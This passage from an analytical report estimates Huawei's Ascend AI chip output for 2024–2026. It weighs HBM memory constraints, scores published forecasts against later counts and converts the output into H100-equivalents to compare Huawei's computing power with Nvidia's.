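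Huawei appears to have planned for this. In its documents, the 96 GB and 144 GB versions of the 950DT both have four stacks and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The 96 GB version probably uses stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, which CXMT would find easier to make. Epoch AI reasons that it can't be a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, because that would leave 108 GB and 3 terabytes per second.

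CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. High prices for ordinary DRAM gave it a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026. When it moves a wafer to HBM, it gives up some of those sales to make stacks that mostly fail.

#### Epoch AI's assumption and the November findings

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs assumes that CXMT increased the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. A full year at the final rate would use 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI accounted for the gradual increase and assumed a five-month production lag, which together cut the estimate by a factor of four.

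It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC, a smaller company, would make a tenth as much as CXMT. At four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, the 240,000 chips need 1.2 million stacks. CXMT would have had to make about 1.4 million working stacks, and XMC about 140,000, in time for Huawei to use them in 2026.

In November 2026, however, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's share prospectus listed no HBM project. XMC had been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but no one had confirmed any output from it. Counterpoint's Neil Shah called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale", according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

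These findings are hard to reconcile with 1.4 million finished stacks. Tom's Hardware does not define "in volume", and much of its reporting on HBM relies on unnamed sources, so CXMT could have been supplying Huawei with HBM3 without publicity. But if CXMT were supplying that much, the Chinese chip industry probably would not be paying grey-market prices. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

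Any HBM3 that CXMT did supply might also have been too slow. Each of the four stacks would have to provide 1 terabyte per second, or 7.8 gigabits per second on each of 1,024 lines, but standard HBM3 runs at 6.4. CXMT's HBM3E should be fast enough in theory, but one of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

The outlook for 2027 depends partly on a plant, due by the end of 2026, that CXMT is building in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Tom's Hardware puts its capacity at about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM output that SemiAnalysis forecasts for CXMT at the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, a full year's output would be enough for only 90,000 Ascend 950DTs, even with no packaging losses.

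### Huawei's own memory

Huawei's in-house memories, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers only if a Chinese factory can make the DRAM. The Russian-language article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* treats them as a way to reduce that dependence, but Huawei has no memory factory, and Mint reports that Huawei has not explained where or how either type is made.

CXMT is the obvious candidate to supply HBM, and the alternatives look weak. Fujian Jinhua sells Huawei about 90% of its output, but that output is DDR4, an older kind of ordinary memory. SwaySure, which Huawei reportedly backs, was still building its factory in late 2026. The analyst Jim Handy told Tom's Hardware that he doubted SwaySure's 28 nm line could make HBM.

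A more ambitious Huawei design appeared in November 2026 in the draft programme for ISSCC 2027, a chip engineering conference in San Francisco. IT之家's *华为将在 ISSCC 2027 展示五层混合键合 HBM、逻辑芯片 3D 堆叠等先进技术* (2026) lists Huawei's talk for 16 February 2027. The talk's title describes a custom HBM with built-in memory controllers, 64 channels and 4,096 data lines, twice as many as in HBM4, the newest standard in mass production.

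More lines allow a stack to move more data even if each line is slow, which would suit a company whose DRAM suppliers are behind. For example, Huawei plans the Ascend 960DT for early 2027 with 9.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If it has four stacks like the 950DT, each must provide 2.4 terabytes per second. Each line would then need to carry 4.7 gigabits per second in a stack with 4,096 lines, compared with 9.4 gigabits per second in an HBM4 stack with 2,048. This is only an illustration, because Huawei has not published the design's speed, and nothing confirms that the 960DT will use it.

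The design would also be difficult to manufacture. Ordinary HBM connects its layers with vertical wires through the silicon and tiny bumps of solder. Huawei's design presses the copper contacts of whole wafers directly together, five layers deep. A factory that stacks separate dies can test them first and use only the good ones, but bonding whole wafers joins every die to the ones above and below it, even if some are defective. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the stacks have five good layers. Spare memory cells can make some of the others usable.

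UA.News' *Huawei plans AI memory with 4,096-bit interface* repeats the Korea Herald's caution that no one outside Huawei knows how far along the memory is or whether Huawei can make it economically. Huawei has not disclosed a manufacturer, yield or production date.

Huawei has reportedly told some customers to expect a good deal of foreign memory in the 960DT. *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that a considerable share of the chip's HBM will come from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Stan relays that it will rely largely on them. This memory can't come from the old stockpile, because the 960DT has up to 288 GB, which would take 18 of the 16 GB stacks that Samsung shipped in 2024. Huawei would need newer HBM, most of which would have to reach China in breach of the US controls.

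## Establishing how many chips were made and scoring the forecasts

Huawei probably shipped about 500,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, and was on course to ship 1.1 to 1.55 million in 2026. These are estimates from research firms that model Huawei's supplies or track shipments, since no outsider has counted the chips. Reports of systems, revenue and orders offer a partial check.

### 2024

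Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024. Nvidia told the US government that Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 chips that year, according to The Wire China. Both figures date from 2025, so neither is a forecast.

Nvidia's range draws partly on SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent check. The two may also measure different things. Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud, and SemiAnalysis could have counted those as shipped while Nvidia left them out of sales. If Huawei kept 57,000 of the 507,000 chips (11%), it sold 450,000, the top of Nvidia's range.

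Epoch AI's count for 2024 covers only the end of the year. It gives about 910,000 chips for late 2024 and 2025 together and 800,000 for 2025 alone, which leaves 110,000 for late 2024. If "late 2024" means the last quarter, a full year at the same rate would come to 440,000. Huawei was probably producing chips more slowly earlier in the year, when ByteDance was receiving only a fraction of the 910Bs it had ordered, which would put the 2024 total below 440,000. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's figures are round numbers and "late 2024" is vague.

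### 2025

The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). That was roughly half of the 1.65 million that all Chinese companies shipped. Since Huawei exports very few, the count for China should be close to its worldwide total.

IDC's count is within 2% of both Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 and SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000. Epoch AI's estimate does little to confirm the forecast, because its memory model starts from the same 13 million HBM stacks as SemiAnalysis's and uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers. IDC has no visible link to either firm, so its count is the best evidence that SemiAnalysis got the total right.

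The news reports do not explain how IDC counts chips, or whether it includes Huawei's smaller inference chips and those in Huawei's own cloud. IDC's published figures are also slightly inconsistent. In Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters story on IDC's next report, four companies account for 95% of China's non-GPU accelerators, but their individual figures total at most 91%. The Huawei count could plausibly be off by a few percent.

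DIGITIMES gives a much lower figure for the industry. It expected Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. If Huawei had half of those, it shipped about 450,000. DIGITIMES counts only "high-end" cloud accelerators, so it probably leaves out weaker cards that IDC includes. Some of IDC's 812,000 may therefore not be 910Bs or 910Cs.

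#### How many were 910Cs?

The sources disagree much more about the number of each chip model than about the total. MEXC's account of the Bloomberg story implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected 653,000, and Epoch AI counts 610,000, including any from late 2024.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei would use at most 1 million dies in 2025. If 300,000 of IDC's 812,000 chips were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs, Huawei needed 1.11 million dies, a little over that limit. If 653,000 were 910Cs, it needed 1.47 million.

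Revenue provides another check on the production figures. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Arámburo, who cites a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify. The German article *Huawei-Aktie* puts the price of a 910C at about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) before an increase in 2026. At that price, SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 910Cs would imply $8.75 billion in revenue from that chip alone, more than the reported total for all of Huawei's AI chips.

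Suppose that a 910B sold for half as much as a 910C, since it has half the silicon and memory. The revenue then equals the price of 560,000 910Cs, and the number of 910Cs, n, follows from IDC's total:

n + (812,000 − n) ÷ 2 = 560,000

n = 308,000

This is very close to Bloomberg's figure, but it depends on two assumptions. If the revenue leaves out the 100,000 910Cs that Huawei had set aside mainly for its own cloud, n rises to 508,000. A price 10% lower would add another 124,000, bringing the result near SemiAnalysis's number. The revenue supports only a range of 300,000 to 610,000, with the lower half somewhat more likely.

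### 2026 so far

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a Huawei plan. In March, before mass production had begun, two insiders told Reuters that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026 (carried by RTHK, 2026). Epoch AI took the same number from Tom's Hardware. The newspaper's figure is also Huawei's expectation, for the whole line. Both figures could be right, but neither is a count of chips made.

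IDC has a count for the first half of the year. Baptista and Pan report that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators from January to June, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. There are several ways to extend that to a full year:

- If the second half only equals the first, the total is 1.14 million.
- IDC expected China's whole market to grow by 19%, to about 4.8 million chips. If Huawei keeps its 28% share, it ships 1.34 million.
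- In 2025 the full year was up to 2.7 times the first half. The same pattern in 2026 gives up to 1.55 million.

To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 chips in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, since the insiders Reuters cited expected full shipments of the 950PR to begin only in the middle of the year.

The 910C could not provide that growth. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out there by late August. Even if Huawei had shipped all 430,000 of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's figure by June, IDC's count would still include another 142,000 chips. Either those were other models, such as early 950PRs or leftover 910Bs, or Epoch AI's figure for the 910C is too low.

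#### The missing 950DTs

Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DTs is the least certain part of the total. On 2 December 2026, 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reported that the chip had been running on Huawei's cloud since August. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the large systems built on it were still being tested. He expected Huawei to supply them in volume at the end of the year or in early 2027.

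Demand far exceeded deliveries. Some companies that had ordered 950DTs in the previous two months would have to wait until the second half of 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

The long queue and the doubts about Chinese HBM make Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 for the 950DT look high. The queue alone doesn't prove that Huawei made few chips, because new US export controls in November had also increased demand. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million would fall to 1.34 million with half as many 950DTs and to 1.18 million with none, so 1.5 million is probably near the top of the plausible range.

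### Systems, money and orders

Huawei announced in September 2026 that it had deployed over 1,000 systems built on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei had made roughly 900,000 910Cs by then, assuming steady output in 2026, while Bloomberg's imply about 720,000. The systems would have used about two-fifths of Epoch AI's total or half of Bloomberg's, which is reasonable because Huawei also sells the chip in ordinary eight-chip servers.

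The 384,000 figure is a minimum, so it is not enough to determine which estimate is right. It is also no test of the US government's limit for 2025, because Huawei installed the systems over more than a year. The announcement did not give the size of each system, and smaller systems would lower the minimum.

Revenue can test more of the 2026 estimate. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year, based on orders it had by May, according to Arámburo. At the prices from early 2026, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in:

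750,000 × $9,000 + 430,000 × $13,400 = $12.5 billion

That nearly matches the $12 billion. Arámburo also reports that most of the orders were for the 950PR, which accounts for 54% of the revenue in this calculation. The revenue therefore supports an output of roughly 1.2 million 950PRs and 910Cs, though some of the orders may not have been delivered.

It is too low to include 320,000 950DTs. *Huawei-Aktie* reports that Huawei raised that chip's price by about 60% in three months, to 250,000 yuan, so the earlier price was about $23,300. At that price, the 950DTs would add $7.5 billion and bring the total to $20 billion.

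Since the chip was not due until the fourth quarter, Huawei may have had few orders for it in May. But Morgan Stanley estimated sales by all Chinese suppliers at about $21 billion in 2026, according to Parekh in *AI*, a newsletter that quotes the Financial Times. Sales of $20 billion by Huawei would leave only about $1 billion for its rivals. They clearly sold more than that, so either Morgan Stanley's estimate was too low or Huawei sold fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected.

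Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* reports the largest orders, putting the three biggest buyers' contracts for the Ascend 950 at 112.8 billion yuan (about $17 billion). The article relies on an unnamed source, and contracts of that size probably run into 2027 and may include other equipment. They are evidence of demand, but they can't be used to calculate how many chips were made in 2026.

Xu admitted that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying The Register. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, also highlights the shortage. The shortage means Huawei was unlikely to have large stocks of unsold chips, so shipments should be close to output. It also means the highest forecasts can't be defended by arguing that Huawei could have made millions more chips but lacked buyers.

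Xu's other claim, that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, conflicts with IDC's count for the first half of 2026, which has Nvidia ahead by 678,000 to 572,000. He may have meant later months, or left out smuggled chips. IDC did not specify whether its Nvidia figure included them.

### The scores

A forecast's score is the predicted number divided by the later estimate. A score of 1 means the forecast matched the later estimate, 2 means it was twice as high, and 0.5 means it was half as high.

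This report scores forecasts of total Ascend production in 2025 against Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 chips. The range for that year runs from 700,000, which Bloomberg's die and 910C figures imply, to IDC's 812,000. For 2026, the report uses Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips and a range of 1.14 to 1.55 million from IDC's half-year count.

The 910C needs its own comparison. For 2025, the range is 300,000 to 610,000, and there is no good reason to pick one number within it. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure is 430,000. The low end is 280,000, which is Epoch AI's estimate without smuggled memory. The high end is 570,000, based on the assumption that every Huawei chip in IDC's first-half count was a 910C and that the 910C then sold out.

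| Forecaster | Year | What it covers | Predicted | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | All Ascend | At most 200,000 | At most 0.25 | 0.25–0.29 |
| Financial Times (Huawei's plan) | 2025 | 910B, 910C | 400,000 | 0.50 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Mizuho | 2025 | All Ascend | 700,000 | 0.88 | 0.86–1.0 |
| Wall Street Journal | 2025 | 910B, 910C | Over 800,000 | At least 1.0 | 0.99–1.1 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | All Ascend | 805,000 | 1.0 | 0.99–1.2 |
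| Nvidia | 2025 | Huawei AI chips | 1 million | 1.25 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 910C | 653,000 | – | 1.1–2.2 |
| McGuire (scenario) | 2025 | 910C | 800,000 | – | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | All Ascend, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 0.17–0.20 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | All Ascend | 700,000 | 0.47 | 0.45–0.61 |
| McGuire (scenario) | 2026 | Huawei AI chips | 2 million | 1.3 | 1.3–1.8 |
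| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | 910C | 600,000 | 1.4 | 1.1–2.1 |
| White House officials, taking "a few" as 3 | 2026 | 910C | 3 million | 7.0 | 5.3–11 |

SemiAnalysis had an easier task than Mizuho because it published in September 2025, when Huawei had already shipped more than half of its chips for the year. Mizuho's April forecast came within about 12%, which is arguably the better result. McGuire deliberately chose numbers that were generous to Huawei, so scores above 1 are consistent with his intent.

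Lutnick's figure of 200,000 "advanced chips" would score the same as Kessler's limit if Lutnick meant Huawei's AI chips. If he meant every Chinese company's AI chips, the figure should be compared with IDC's 1.65 million, which gives a score of 0.12.

For 2026, Bloomberg's sources were too high on the 910C and too low on the total because their plan did not include the 950PR. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips amounts to 3 million dies, so the plan's 1.6 million dies score 0.53. The 950's dies are smaller, so the plan was closer when measured by silicon area, scoring 0.67 to 0.75 depending on their exact size.

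CSIS gave no annual forecast, but Allen concluded in early 2025 that China would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. Shipments for 2024 and 2025 total 1.3 million, and 2026 would bring the total to between 2.5 and 2.9 million. He was right, but it took longer because of memory, which he had left out of his calculation.

Nvidia also predicted that SMIC would have made over 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026. Nobody has published how many dies came from SMIC, but subtraction gives a rough figure. Using SemiAnalysis's count for 2024 and Epoch AI's for the next two years, the working 910Bs and 910Cs contain:

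507,000 + 1,410,000 + 860,000 = 2,777,000 dies

At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei needed about 3.5 million dies. TSMC had supplied 2 to 2.9 million, which leaves 0.6 to 1.5 million for SMIC to supply. That is enough for 230,000 to 590,000 working 910Cs. On these figures, Nvidia's forecast was too high by a factor of 1.2 to 3.

### What could the 200,000 have meant?

When Kessler testified on 12 June 2025, Huawei had probably already shipped more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IDC counts over 300,000 for January to June, or about 270,000 by the day of the hearing if shipments were evenly spread. Unless IDC is badly wrong, Kessler's limit can't have been correct for all the Ascend chips Huawei could finish in 2025, though he may have meant something narrower.

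He used the word "capacity", which makes the figure harder to defend, because capacity is the most a factory can make. A capacity of 200,000 is compatible with shipments of 800,000 only if most of the shipped chips used parts from an earlier year.

Huawei did have such parts, so Kessler could have been counting only the dies that SMIC could make. A low estimate of SMIC's capacity and yield gives just under 200,000 910Cs a year. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have covered all of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025. Counting only SMIC's production would also make sense for an official responsible for export controls, which aim to limit what China can make for itself.

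Kessler's wording fits this less well. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, which seems to refer to finished products.

That remark fits better if Kessler was counting only 910Cs. Huawei had offered its customers 200,000 of those for 2025, and US officials could have learned of the offer. But Kessler spoke of Ascend chips in general, and his limit would then leave out the 100,000 910Cs that Huawei was keeping and several hundred thousand 910Bs.

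Low yields could also produce the number. CSIS's 2 million TSMC dies were enough for 1 million 910Cs, and Reuters had reported a 20% yield for that chip. If the department applied that yield to finished packages:

1,000,000 × 0.20 = 200,000

There is no evidence that anyone did this calculation. With the 40% yield that the press was reporting by February 2025, it gives 400,000. Poor yield at SMIC alone could not have kept the total so low, because Huawei already had the TSMC dies.

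Kessler most likely counted only SMIC's production and assumed a low yield. If so, his figure would be a defensible estimate of what China could make without TSMC. Members of Congress who took it as the number of chips Huawei could sell in 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of four.

### Could Huawei have made a few million 910Cs?

The White House estimate for 2026 fails on memory. Three million 910Cs need:

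3,000,000 × 8 = 24,000,000 HBM stacks

At an 80% packaging yield, the number of HBM stacks needed rises to 30 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in total, and Huawei had used most of its share by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 430,000 910Cs would take 4.3 million stacks. Adding the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT gives 6.3 million, about a quarter of the minimum needed. Even two million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks.

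Logic dies would have been less of an obstacle. Three million working 910Cs require 7.5 million good dies at the same packaging yield. If SMIC got 32 good dies from each wafer, it would need about 19,500 wafers a month, a third of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected it to have in 2026. That would have been a huge commitment to one product, but someone who considered only logic dies could have believed the three million figure. The story quoted by the House Select Committee on China called it an estimate of "production capacity", which would fit a calculation based on logic dies alone.

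Both published accounts name the 910C, and for that chip the officials' estimate was too high by a factor of at least five. Officials may also have meant more than the 910C, which would make the error much smaller. Three million is about twice the later estimate for all Ascend chips, and "a few million" is about right for AI chips from every Chinese company, since DIGITIMES expected 2.1 million high-end ones in 2026.

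### SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026

SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips, assuming that Huawei would have only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure for 950DTs with Chinese memory is 240,000, so the forecast scores 1.0 to 1.25.

This score may make the forecast look more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI's number is probably too high. If Chinese suppliers provided only half as much usable HBM as Epoch AI assumed, the score rises to between 2.1 and 2.5, and SemiAnalysis would have overestimated the one supply it was trying to predict.

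SemiAnalysis's figure was far too low as a forecast of total output. Huawei shipped about twice as many chips in the first six months of 2026 as SemiAnalysis expected for the whole year.

Foreign memory explains only part of the error. Without the 430,000 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs that used it, Epoch AI's total is still 990,000, more than three times the forecast. The rest is the 950PR, which was designed around slower memory, a possibility Patel and colleagues did not allow for.

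Patel and colleagues also predicted in the same article that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, that was also too low. The foreign memory Huawei already held, which they had expected to be gone by then, was enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Adding the 750,000 950PRs and the 240,000 950DTs that use Chinese HBM brings the total to 1.27 million without any smuggled memory.

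## Converting chips into computing power and comparing it with Nvidia's

In 2026 Huawei was on course to produce about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output that year at 5.9 million chips and Huawei's at 1.5 million. The gap in computing power is wider because the average Nvidia chip does more than six times as much arithmetic per second.

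### The chips on paper

A chip's peak arithmetic rate is measured in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of operations a second. A petaflop (PFLOPS) is a thousand teraflops. The rate depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8, and a chip that supports both usually runs FP8 operations twice as fast. "Dense" rates exclude the doubling from skipping zeros that many advertised rates include.

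| Chip | Dense FP16 (TFLOPS) | Dense FP8 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | About 390 | No native support | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | About 780 | No native support | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 500 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | About 500 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | No native support | 80 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
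| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2,250 | About 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 |

The Nvidia figures are from the company's published specifications for its server chips. The 910B's arithmetic rate and bandwidth are half the 910C's, because the 910C is essentially two 910Bs. The 950's FP16 rate assumes the usual ratio of half the FP8 rate. Epoch AI's totals imply the 910C's rate of 780, which agrees with McGuire's figure of 80% of the H200's processing performance.

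Early descriptions of the 910B as close to the A100 were fair on paper. Its arithmetic rate is about 25% higher, though it has 20% less memory and bandwidth. The 910C is also fairly close to the H100, with 79% of its FP16 rate, 96% of its bandwidth and 60% more memory. (How fast the two chips run real models is another matter.)

The Ascend 950 doesn't fit this pattern. Some analysts call it roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The 950DT roughly matches the H200's memory capacity and comes close to its bandwidth, but both versions of the 950 have only half the H200's arithmetic rate, and the 950PR has only a third of its bandwidth.

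Another common description was that Huawei was "a generation behind" Nvidia. This was about right in 2025, because the 910C was a little weaker than the H100 and Nvidia was already selling the next generation, Blackwell. By late 2026 it understated the gap, because the 950 had half the arithmetic rate of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia was about to follow Blackwell with Rubin. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years.

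The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the measure. The B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth, 4.5 times its FP8 rate and 6.75 times its FP4 rate. FP4 is a 4-bit format better suited to running trained models than to training new ones.

### Why the 950 can look weaker than the 910C

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is the arithmetic rate multiplied by the number of bits:

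910C: 780 × 16 = 12,480

Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

By this measure, the 950 is 36% weaker than its predecessor. McGuire suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful AI chips, and that TSMC might have made most or all of the earlier 910Bs and 910Cs.

Most of the drop comes from using less silicon. The 950's two 400 mm² dies have 60% of the area of the 910C's two 665 mm² dies, and the chip has 64% of the 910C's processing performance. That fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield at SMIC.

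But the 950 also uses N+3, a denser process than the 910C's, and gets only about 7% more performance per square millimetre, partly because Huawei used some of the area to make the chip easier to program. The 950 supports SIMT, the execution model that Nvidia's CUDA software relies on. Earlier Ascends used a design that needs less silicon but is harder to program and incompatible with software written for Nvidia chips.

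The H100's single die measures 814 mm², almost the same as the 950's two dies together, so the amount of silicon can't explain the gap between the two chips. Epoch AI lists other causes of Nvidia's lead over the 950, including the design of the matrix units, clock speed, the power available to the chip and its internal data paths.

For a model that runs in FP8, the 950 is faster than the 910C. The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so it would have to run the model in FP16 at up to 780 TFLOPS, compared with 1,000 for the 950. Developers can also convert a model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C supports, but that takes extra work. In the first half of 2026, the 950PR was the only Chinese AI processor with FP8, according to Tom's Hardware. Total processing performance doesn't reflect the benefit of FP8 support, because it counts one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit ones.

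### From chips to H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each into H100-equivalents by dividing its dense FP8 rate by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. For the 910C it divides the FP16 rate by the H100's 989 instead:

Ascend 950: 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51

910C: 780 ÷ 989 = 0.79

Epoch AI's 2026 output consists of 1.07 million 950s (750,000 of the PR and 320,000 of the DT) and 430,000 910Cs:

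1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 = 540,000 + 340,000 = 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip, because most of them are B300s and Rubins. Huawei's share is therefore:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8%

Epoch AI finds a share of no more than 6%, even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges. The gap is so large that errors in the count of Huawei chips hardly affect the comparison. If Huawei made no 950DTs in 2026, its total would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

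Bloomberg reported in early September that Huawei had already made hundreds of thousands of 950DTs that year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为据报将上调最先进AI晶片零售单价多达60%*. That supports Epoch AI's figure of 320,000, which had seemed too high because of the delivery delays and the shortage of Chinese HBM. But the report may be referring to logic dies that didn't have memory yet, since Huawei's sales staff were telling customers at about the same time that HBM was especially scarce.

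The IFP estimate that Feith gave the Senate put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. One B300 equals about 2.3 H100s at FP8, so by the same method IFP's range is about 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is 2.4 to 6 times as high. If IFP instead used total processing performance, the B300's FP4 rate makes it equal to 3.4 H100s, and IFP's range becomes 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, which is still well below Epoch AI's total.

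H100-equivalents measure how much computing the chips could do if their arithmetic units were always busy. Epoch AI thinks the real gap with Nvidia is wider, because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and leaves more of the hardware idle.

### Counting bandwidth instead

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which often limits decode more than arithmetic does. Multiplying each model's output by its bandwidth gives:

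950PR: 750,000 × 1.6 = 1.20 million TB/s

910C: 430,000 × 3.2 = 1.38 million TB/s

950DT: 320,000 × 4.0 = 1.28 million TB/s

Huawei's total bandwidth is 3.86 million TB/s, equal to that of 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI does not give a bandwidth total for Nvidia, but it puts Huawei's at 0.3 million H100s, or 1.4% of Nvidia's, which implies about 21 million for Nvidia. The 1.15 million total for Huawei is about 5.5% of that, compared with 3.8% for arithmetic.

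Epoch AI's 1.4% covers only part of Huawei's output, the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM. It leaves out the 910Cs, the 950PRs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory. Those 240,000 chips equal 1.4% of Nvidia's output by bandwidth, but only about 0.5% by arithmetic rate.

The improvement for Huawei's whole output is smaller because the 950PR accounts for half of the chips and 43% of the arithmetic but only 31% of the bandwidth. Huawei designed that chip for prefill, so measuring it by bandwidth undervalues it.

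### The Council on Foreign Relations' forecast

In December 2025 McGuire forecast Huawei's computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's under two sets of assumptions. In the high case, which was deliberately generous to Huawei, the figure was about 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it was under 3% and fell to 1% by 2027.

Epoch AI's 3.8% for 2026 nearly matches the high case, but partly because the two assumed different numbers for Nvidia. McGuire's high case had Huawei making 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s in 2026, and his median case had half as many of each:

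High: 1,000,000 × 0.79 + 1,000,000 × 0.505 = 1.3 million H100-equivalents

Median: 500,000 × 0.79 + 500,000 × 0.505 = 650,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 is closer to the median. McGuire also expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips, 14% more than Epoch AI's figure, and this lowered Huawei's share. Huawei's share would be 5.6% and 2.8% in his two cases if Nvidia's total were Epoch AI's 23 million H100-equivalents.

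For 2025, McGuire's high case of 800,000 910Cs is worth about 630,000 H100-equivalents. If that was 5% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia produced about 12.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei probably made around 800,000 chips that year, but only 300,000 to 610,000 of them were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, Huawei's total was 430,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% to 4.4% of Nvidia's, which is again between the two cases.

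His main conclusion, that Huawei produces only a few percent of Nvidia's computing power, therefore holds up well. His prediction that the share would keep shrinking is harder to judge. The uncertainty ranges for 2025 and 2026 overlap, and his 2027 figures assume that Huawei makes only 950s, but Huawei has since moved its next chip to an earlier date.

### What the chips cost

Epoch AI had no reliable price for the 950DT, so it assumed $20,000, compared with about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar.

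On 10 September 2026, Bloomberg reported the 60% price increase to 250,000 yuan. According to Lianhe Zaobao's account, Huawei set the new price with reference to Nvidia's B200. A Reuters story published in The Standard that month, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, put the price above 250,000 yuan, up 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract.

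The two reports are consistent. If the price rose to 250,000 yuan, Bloomberg's 60% increase implies a price of about 156,000 yuan three months earlier, and Reuters' range implies 167,000 to 208,000 yuan two months earlier, so Huawei may have raised the price in steps. The 156,000 yuan figure is about $23,300, so Epoch AI's assumption was reasonable for the middle of the year but later became outdated.

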